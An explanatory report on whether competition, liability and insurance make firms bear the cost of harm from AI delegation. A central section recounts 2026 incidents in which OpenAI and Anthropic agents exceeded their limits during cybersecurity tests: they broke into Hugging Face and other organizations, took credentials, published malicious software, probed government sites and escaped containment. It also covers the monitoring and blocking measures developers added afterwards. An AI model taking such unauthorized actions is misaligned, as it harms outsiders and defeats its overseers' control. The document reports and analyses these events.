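Suppliers are fairly concentrated. In the 2024 survey by British regulators, the three most-named suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that financial firms listed. But general-purpose models like those behind chatbots made up only 17% of AI uses, according to Sisodia, and very few uses of any kind ran without human involvement. At that time, a fault in one popular model would have affected many firms' research and paperwork before it affected their loans or trades.

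Buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The tests were not about trading or lending, so they show that models make many of the same mistakes, but not what this would cost a bank.

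However, language models herded less than people in one trading experiment. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave the models a classic laboratory test in which traders can follow either their own information or the crowd, and compared the results with those of the original experiments on people. But the models could be led to follow the crowd when explicitly instructed to maximize profit, an instruction that a trading firm is quite likely to give. And if many firms' models have the same information and interpret it in the same way, they may all sell at once without copying each other.

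## How did AI developers respond when their agents harmed outsiders in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers, and both developers admitted it. It was therefore clear who should stop, which can be hard to determine when many firms' systems cause harm together. Nobody had approved the break-ins beforehand, so these were delegated decisions, and the victims were outsiders. Both developers stopped some of their most important work in response, even though they had little reason to change if competition corrects mistakes only when the delegator bears the loss.

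### Who was hurt, and who noticed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, detected an intruder in its systems in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

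On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had found the attack itself and told the public about it five days earlier. By July 28, OpenAI had found four more services that its agents breached in the same incident, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini he was "not really sure" why a leading developer wouldn't monitor its agents constantly.

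OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which showed that Claude models had broken into three organizations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 outside systems.

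Anthropic began its review on July 23, started notifying the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. That was quick, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one victim had probably gone about three months without knowing. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

Anthropic looked for these cases because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and OpenAI did that only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. If Hugging Face had been less alert, all of these incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

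The number of known cases then grew. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Many of them may have suffered no damage. OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on the websites of the SEC and the US Department of Education, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The SEC reported no access to nonpublic information, and the Department of Education reported no effect on its databases. Condon also mentioned disclosures by several other AI companies.

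In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. It called the attack on Hugging Face the most severe it had found, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

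### What it cost, and who paid

Hugging Face didn't sue. In late July Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of cash, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed, according to TechSpot. Anthropic said it was helping the two organizations it had reached to repair the damage, but did not mention compensation.

On September 3, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for about $13 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the attack did not ruin the company's owners. Nobody outside the deal can say whether the price would have been higher without the breach. The sale may make a lawsuit less likely, because OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia.

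OpenAI's best-documented cost is its own investigation. The company said the investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialized AI chips, which three outside experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini considered $7 million a safe guess. She added that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed research and did not increase spending.

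Suppose the investigation cost OpenAI $7 million, Hugging Face spent $3 million on its response, and 100 other organizations spent $20,000 each. Total harm would be $12 million, and OpenAI would have borne 58% of it without compensating anyone. The figures for Hugging Face and the other organizations are invented, but they show how a developer can bear a larger share of the harm than it appears to.

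The basic test uses expected harm, though, and an agent that breaks into a hospital might do damage that OpenAI couldn't repair however much it spent. The cost of an incident that turned out fairly mild is weak evidence of how much of the harm the developer would bear in the worst ones.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. The lawsuit was the first over the attack to draw wide attention. The group accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and claimed that it had diverted its own staff and money to deal with the incident. It asked for an order against further unauthorized access, which could prevent future harm but would not pay Hugging Face or anyone else for the harm already done. OpenAI says the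 lawsuit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the developers stopped

The table lists the main pauses. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to release the Astra model at the time of the attack, and says the model was not involved.

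| Developer | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models, including Astra | Two weeks, starting in July |
| OpenAI | A large training run for later versions of Astra | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | July 23 until August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training of unreleased models | Several weeks, mostly over by August 31 |
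| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on September 28 |

Both developers made changes during these pauses. Anthropic built software that can block an agent's action before it takes effect if the agent seems to be leaving its test environment. It also asked outside testers to monitor every test as it runs. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and network controls and trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably. In one OpenAI test run without the usual safeguards, an earlier model tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

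That result comes from OpenAI itself, and later events make it less reassuring. On September 20, 23 days after the large training run restarted, another OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet. The company contained it and paused again. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) also mentions reports of a canceled release.

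The research model was probably the cause of OpenAI's second training pause, which began days before the company announced it on September 25. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, so the pause must have begun on September 20. It looked like a response to the incidents on government websites because OpenAI had disclosed them only hours before announcing the pause.

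OpenAI did not announce until October 23 that training had resumed. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

The repairs are also hard to check. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on October 22 that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

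### Why would a firm that pays for little of the harm stop at all?

The simplest explanation is that the developers found they had underestimated the risk. That discovery could lead a firm to stop even if it bears only a small share of the harm.

The firm in the earlier example pays for a quarter of the harm. If it believed the yearly risk was 5% and an incident convinces it that the risk is actually 12%, its expected cost rises from $5 million to $12 million. That is more than its $10 million gain, so it pauses. If new safeguards then cut the risk to 8%, its expected cost falls to $8 million and it starts again, even though the risk is still far too high for society.

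The events of 2026 fit this pattern of stopping, repairing and restarting, but they also fit a more hopeful account in which the developers waited until their systems were safe enough for everyone. The two accounts differ in how much risk remained when training restarted, which no outsider knows. The pauses therefore don't refute the claim that competition corrects only the harm that falls on the firm itself, since even a firm that ignores most of the harm it causes will sometimes pause.

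In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity danger. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

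Such a model could also attack its developer, so the developer has a selfish reason to be careful. Anthropic's behavior before the incidents suggests that this motive matters. In April it began a company-wide security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It was worried about attackers stealing its models and about the growing number of agents inside its own systems. In its August post, Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the three break-ins happened.

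So Anthropic took expensive precautions before any public scandal but left a gap where failures would mainly hurt outsiders, as the claim predicts. But a contractor ran the environment, so the gap could also exist because each company relied on the other to check it. Anthropic had also taken some precautions that didn't only protect itself, such as freezing changes to its training environments for about a month in April, partly to stop models from learning to cheat.

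### Pressure from outside

Governments gave the developers another reason to stop. Breaking into a company's computers is a felony when a person does it, but Forlini noted that the law is unclear about AI agents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had started investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

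The companies had reason to take such threats seriously because a government order had already taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June (Fortune, 2026). Such an order, like the loss of Cruise's permits, can cost a company far more than compensating a victim.

But the Senate inquiry can't have caused the first pauses, which had ended or nearly ended by then. In September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If OpenAI feared federal rules that month, it was either responding to a fairly distant threat or hoping to keep it distant by showing restraint.

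Some of the outsiders were also unusually powerful. OpenAI's agents had found information on the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere. The SEC reviews the documents of any company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States, as OpenAI was planning to do. Because it could delay the sale, the SEC had much more influence over OpenAI than a patient refused nursing care has over her insurer.

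The planned share sales could have made developers more careful even if no regulator intervened. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft documents on June 1, before anyone knew of the break-ins. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some unnamed investors later valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If the incidents lowered that valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $15 billion, about 2,000 times the likely cost of OpenAI's investigation.

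That calculation assumes that investors care, but the studies of reputational loss give some reason to doubt this when the victims are strangers. The same investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, but the valuation fell after a presentation about the company's finances, not after a new incident. Anthropic also went ahead with the sale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The prospectus warned buyers of the danger, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

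Employees also pressed for caution, but probably too late to have caused the first pauses. By August 31 many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 over the risks of AI, and the company's head of alignment science agreed with him, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). By then Anthropic had already restarted most of what it had paused. Employees at companies that are about to sell shares also have a financial reason to avoid a long delay.

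### Did customers leave?

Customers had reason to worry about their own systems, because developers sell them agents built from the same kinds of model. Their concern could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that ignores its authorized limits is a defective product for any buyer. It explains a training pause less well, because a model in training has no customers to hurt, although later customers may benefit from the repairs.

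Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that many customers left. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports the second- and third-quarter figures below from an amended filing. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $16.29 billion minus the second-quarter figure. Quarterly figures like these are usually unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase over the previous quarter |
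|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | Not calculated |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter when it disclosed the break-ins, but the evidence is too weak to blame the break-ins. Few companies could have kept growing at 144% a quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and its data retention rules, and that rivals' models had improved. He thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI that quarter, although OpenAI's agents had caused the more notorious incident. If customers had been punishing developers for harming outsiders, OpenAI should have suffered more.

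Reports of OpenAI's own revenue support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. A mid-August report put its annual recurring revenue at just over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion. Such a large jump in six weeks suggests the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

The number of large customers is more reliable. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 30, compared with more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Because that count covers 12 months, it would be slow to reflect any departures that began in August. Some customers may also have stayed because the developers paused, in which case the threat of losing them worked without showing up in the revenue.

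### How much restraint can one developer afford?

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A two-week pause that delayed all of a company's growth at that rate by two weeks would reduce its revenue by about $830 million per quarter. This estimate is probably much too high for the pauses of 2026, because the developers kept selling their existing models and could make up some of the lost time. But even a tenth of that would be more than ten times the likely cost of OpenAI's investigation. The pauses may therefore have been the most expensive part of the response, although they did not compensate the victims.

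The companies could also learn from each other without losing customers first. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic urged other developers to run similar reviews. Markets need firms to copy more careful practices, but Anthropic copied OpenAI because it realized it might have the same problem, not because being careful had made OpenAI more profitable.

Both companies were famous, closely watched and preparing to sell shares, so other firms that run AI agents may respond differently. A small software company whose agent damages a stranger's database has no senators or stock market investors watching it, and the owner may never find out whose agent did it.

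In its August post, Anthropic supported a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own. That would fit the earlier example of two rivals, in which a firm that waits alone loses business to the other. A developer can pause for 11 days without falling far behind, but it could lose its place among the leaders if it paused for a year. Neither company paused for nearly that long.

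## Can liability and insurance return the cost to the delegator?

OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, but the pauses compensated nobody. Liability law can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, and the prospect of paying can make it more careful beforehand. How much of the cost the firm bears depends on the legal rule, what victims can prove, and whether the firm or its insurer has enough money.

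### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

The firm in the earlier example gains $10 million a year by delegating, but has a 5% chance each year of causing $400 million of harm. Suppose $2 million of testing a year would cut the risk to 3%, and courts would consider this testing reasonable. The table shows what happens if the firm tests its system and then delegates.

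| Expected result for one year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from delegating | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of testing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Compensation the firm expects to pay | $0 | $12 million |
| Firm's net result | +$8 million | −$4 million |
| Harm left with the victims | $12 million | $0 |

Both strict liability and negligence give a firm that delegates a good reason to test, because skipping the tests would raise its expected compensation to $20 million. But only strict liability gives it a reason to wait. Under negligence, a firm that has met the standard pays for none of the harm, so it delegates even though the expected loss to society is $4 million a year.

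Negligence law is a weak remedy for premature delegation that was carried out with reasonable care. Shavell points out that courts usually judge how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it or how often. A court could still decide that delegating at all was negligent.

Under a negligence rule, victims must also show what a careful firm would have done, which is hard when the technology is new and experts disagree about how to test it. Strict liability avoids this problem but may make victims less careful, so many strict liability rules reduce the payment to a victim who was partly at fault.

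### Tracing the harm

Under both rules, a victim has to find out who caused the harm. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software package registry, to suspend new signups. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. Their clues included "oai" in some of the package names and code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. If the packages had been named differently, the researchers might have had much less evidence.

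Even a victim who knows whose agent did the damage may not win in court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access. Intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

If a firm has to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, a court could restore its incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damage in the cases that succeed. Punitive damages, like those against Tesla, can have this effect, but juries don't normally calculate them this way. Another remedy is to make the defendant hand over its records, so that more victims can prove their cases.

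### Dividing the blame

Several parties may contribute to one bad decision by an AI. A developer trains the model, a vendor builds it into a product, a business gives the product access to its systems, and an employee puts it to work. More than one of them may be able to prevent the harm. The developer can train the model not to attack other computers, but only the business knows that it gave the product the password to its payroll system.

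When two firms share the blame, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from either of them. If a court holds a developer 60% responsible for $1 million of harm and a bankrupt business 40% responsible, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer. Without this rule, the victim would get $600,000. The rule can make a developer pay for someone else's mistake, but it also gives the developer a reason to ask whether its customers have insurance.

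Developers can try to shift the cost by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. This isn't always harmful, since the business is the delegator and now has more reason to check the system. A business that understands the risk and can pay for mistakes will also demand a lower price, much as fees adjust to liability in Tsoy's model.

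A clause that shifts liability from the provider to its customers does more damage when customers don't know how often the model fails or are too small to pay for the harm. Third parties who never agreed to the contract can still sue the provider, but they have to prove their case.

### Small losses for many people

If a pricing system overcharges 2 million people by $20 each, the total harm is $40 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A group lawsuit can combine the claims, though its organizers have to find the victims and show that they suffered similar harm. If the firm ends up fully compensating one victim in ten, it pays $4 million of the $40 million, so its internalized share is 0.1.

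A public authority can sue instead. American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission already act against deceptive business practices, and a $40 million penalty would deter the firm as much as $40 million in compensation, even if the victims received none of it. Neither method works well for harm such as the gradual loss of people's skills, because no court could determine which firm owes how much to whom.

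### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still covers older products.

Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The preamble to the final draft includes software that customers use over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

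The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people may expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. But a claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't disclose that evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. Manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and they can't use a contract to limit what an injured person may claim.

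The directive's biggest gap is in the losses it covers. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and lost data. It does not cover data used for work, property used only for work, discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses.

| If this happened in the EU | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Defective driving software injures a pedestrian | Yes |
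| A defective AI agent permanently deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into a company and destroys its database | No, because the victim is a company |
| Hiring software rejects someone because of her age | No, because the harm is discrimination |
| A bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An insurer's software wrongly ends a patient's care | Possibly, if her health suffers, but not for the cost of care alone |

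Victims in the last four cases may have claims under other laws. But many of the decisions discussed earlier whose harms fall mainly on other people, such as those about jobs and benefits, are largely outside the directive.

The directive also holds manufacturers, importers and sometimes sellers liable, but not firms that merely use the product. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system and lets it decide alone is not liable under the directive, even if it does so too early. The developer may be liable and may raise its price to cover the cost. But if the developer can't see how each hospital uses the system, it will charge careful and careless hospitals the same price. However, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use or substantially modifies one it has bought.

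In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI, including against firms that use it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defense could excuse the kind of surprising failure that makes early delegation to AI dangerous. But a product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so the defense won't protect a developer that learns of a fault and doesn't fix it. Member states can also remove the defense for some products.

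### American law in December 2026

The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents when Dickinson Wright reviewed the law on November 9, but older rules already put some costs on the delegator. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a contract made by a firm's software bind the firm even if no person reviewed it. If an AI purchasing agent orders ten times too much steel, the firm probably has to pay for it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

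Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that the system caused the harm, say that they could not have foreseen it, or blame someone else, so the law doesn't create strict liability. Utah has had a similar rule for consumer protection cases since 2024.

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules:

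- A firm that knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes damage by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not build in reasonable safeguards.

Both rules depend on fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing for any harm that still occurs. The bill might help a victim like Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help a rejected job applicant. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could go to prison under the bill. The threat of prison could influence managers who wouldn't have to pay the company's damages themselves.

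Other bills cover more than hacking. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Hawley's office). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

The Hawley-Murphy bill was still a proposal in November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, sees openings for bipartisan AI laws in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but considers their scope and timing uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on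 December 4, predicts that AI legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

### How an insurer can make a firm more careful

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a firm that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer now has a reason to prevent the losses, and it can use the price and terms of the policy to influence the firm.

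In the example, testing costs $2 million and cuts expected harm from $20 million to $12 million. An insurer that can inspect the tests could lower a strictly liable firm's premium by $8 million if the firm tests, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm tests, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm saves $2 million by not testing.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes tools insurers have besides the premium. They can make the firm pay the first part of each loss, refuse to cover a firm that doesn't follow certain safety practices, or reject a claim if the firm broke the terms of its policy. Some insurers pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

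Insurance could also address the judgment-proof problem, but probably only if the law makes firms buy it. In the example, an uninsured firm worth $100 million expects to lose only $5 million a year, while full cover would cost about $20 million, so the firm won't buy it voluntarily. If the law required full cover, the premium would exceed the $10 million gain and the firm would wait.

Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where something already makes firms careless, such as an inability to pay for the harm, a race with rivals, an expected government rescue or overconfident founders. Insurers have less to add when products hurt the firm's own customers, because customers and the courts already put pressure on the firm. The studies of reputational loss suggest the same.

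Whether insurers use their influence well depends on the kind of risk, the kind of policyholder and the insurance market. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win business, and to policyholders that complied only on paper or hid information. Safety research that one insurer pays for may also benefit its rivals' clients as much as its own.

Trout therefore proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI to carry insurance only for catastrophic risks. One specialized insurer would cover the few major developers, and ideally they would own it together. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, which would give it a reason to want strict inspections. The law would also stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns.

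Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the paper. The proposal is based on economic theory and experience in other industries, and no AI developer has yet had to buy this kind of insurance.

### What insurers will sell

So far, insurers offer far less cover than the largest developers might need. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, says Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, about a fifth of the verdict against Tesla for one crash. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover but can't buy it anywhere.

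Other insurers are preparing to withdraw AI coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the generative AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

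An insurance exclusion may make a rich firm more careful because the firm now bears the loss itself. But a firm with few assets was never going to pay much, so the exclusion mainly leaves its victims without compensation.

Most existing insurance does little to encourage care with AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. These policies may pay some victims, but an insurer that hasn't thought about AI will charge careful and reckless firms the same. Specialist policies can encourage more care, because insurers often test a system before they cover it.

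Insurers are particularly afraid of one model failing at many firms at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, expects to pay out $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, claims will exceed $200 million only once or twice in a thousand years. If all the clients depend on one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but have a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

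Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not afford a provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

A policy's wording can matter as much as its limit. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) points out that thousands of actions by AI agents might count as one event or as many. Suppose agents break into 1,000 companies and do $60,000 of damage at each. The operator's policy pays up to $50 million per event, after the operator has paid the first $100,000 for each event. If the attacks count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million. If they count as 1,000 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below $100,000.

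The cost may also fall on the victim's insurer instead of the operator's. Stewarts expects that a victim's cyber policy may cover an attack by an AI agent, while the operator's liability policy will usually pay only if the operator did something wrong. Unless the victim's insurer recovers the money from the operator, other businesses will pay for the attack through their premiums.

### Harm that no firm could pay for

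Governments have several ways to deal with harm that is too large for liability alone. The table applies them to the example firm, again worth $100 million, with premiums equal to expected claims.

| Rule | Cost the firm expects each year | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $5 million | Delegates |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $400 million | $20 million | Waits |
| Insurance for the first $50 million, with the state paying the rest | $2.5 million | Delegates |
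| Liability and a tax of $15 million a year | $20 million | Waits |
| Permission from a regulator | Only the cost of applying | Depends on the regulator |

Compulsory insurance works well in this example, but if the law requires $400 million of cover and insurers offer only $50 million, the firm can't legally delegate even if its system is safe.

A state backstop solves that problem by weakening the firm's incentive. The best-known precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without it. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The act added up to $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments that every reactor owner must make after a serious accident at any plant. Together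 with private insurance, these payments would now provide about $16 billion.

This arrangement gives reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety. But the limit means they don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan put the cost of compensating people for the Fukushima disaster at ¥7.9 trillion, or about $70 billion at the time. An American reactor owner also needs a license, so regulators don't rely on liability to keep plants safe.

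Some insurance and AI industry officials also want a government backstop for AI. If the government doesn't charge for the risk, a backstop will encourage firms to delegate earlier, as Price-Anderson encouraged companies to build reactors. A backstop makes more sense when private insurers are too cautious than when developers are too bold.

Governments can tax a firm before any harm occurs, without waiting for victims to sue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that they already know how to collect taxes, and that Congress can pass many tax laws with a simple majority in the Senate. The revenue could also pay for inspectors. But firms may pass the tax on to customers or move the work abroad, and it is hard to define which activities count as AI. The paper considers taxes a poor remedy for some harms to people's rights, such as discrimination.

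A tax also has to reflect each firm's risk. In the example, $15 million a year is the expected harm that the firm won't pay for. Another firm of the same size might have a much safer system, with a 1% yearly risk. Society would gain $6 million a year if that firm delegated. But the firm would expect to pay $1 million in damages, and with the same $15 million tax its costs would exceed its gain. The government would have to measure every system's risk to set the right tax.

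A regulator that gives permission in advance needs the same information, and the developer usually knows more about its system than the regulator does. But requiring permission works even if the firm is poor or its victims would never sue. California could keep Cruise's driverless cars off the road whatever the company was willing to pay. In 1984 Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage over liability when injurers can't pay or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability has the advantage when injurers understand the risk better than regulators do. All three conditions may hold for the most dangerous AI systems, so neither liability nor regulation is clearly sufficient for them.

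### Would heavy liability delay useful delegation?

Many Republicans in Congress worry that strict rules would put the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. An economic argument against heavy liability is that a strictly liable firm pays for all the harm its system causes, even though customers may get much of the benefit.

If customers gain $15 million a year in addition to the firm's $10 million, delegation is worthwhile for society once the expected harm falls below $25 million, which corresponds to a yearly failure risk of 6.25%. The firm waits until the risk falls below 2.5%. If the risk halves every year, it starts about 16 months too late. If the firm charges enough to keep a third of what customers gain, the delay falls to about nine months.

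Liability can also delay delegation if it applies only to AI. Suppose a firm's employees cause $15 million of harm a year, none of which the firm has to pay for. An AI system doing the same job would cause $12 million, all of which the firm would have to pay for. The firm may keep using employees because it is cheaper, even though they cause more harm. Applying the same liability rule to both would solve this. The preamble to the EU directive says that victims should have the same protection whatever technology harmed them.

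Fear of a ruinous loss may also keep firms from adopting AI, and insurance can reduce that fear. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms over 300 days, using a language model to make the firms' decisions. By the end, 84% of firms had adopted AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they could not. On average, about one firm went bankrupt with insurance available and about four without it.

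The researchers ran each version of the simulation only three times, and simulated managers may not behave like real ones. They also held moral hazard constant, so the simulation can't show whether insurance would make firms careless. A higher adoption rate also doesn't show that the extra firms were right to adopt AI, since some may have done so too early.
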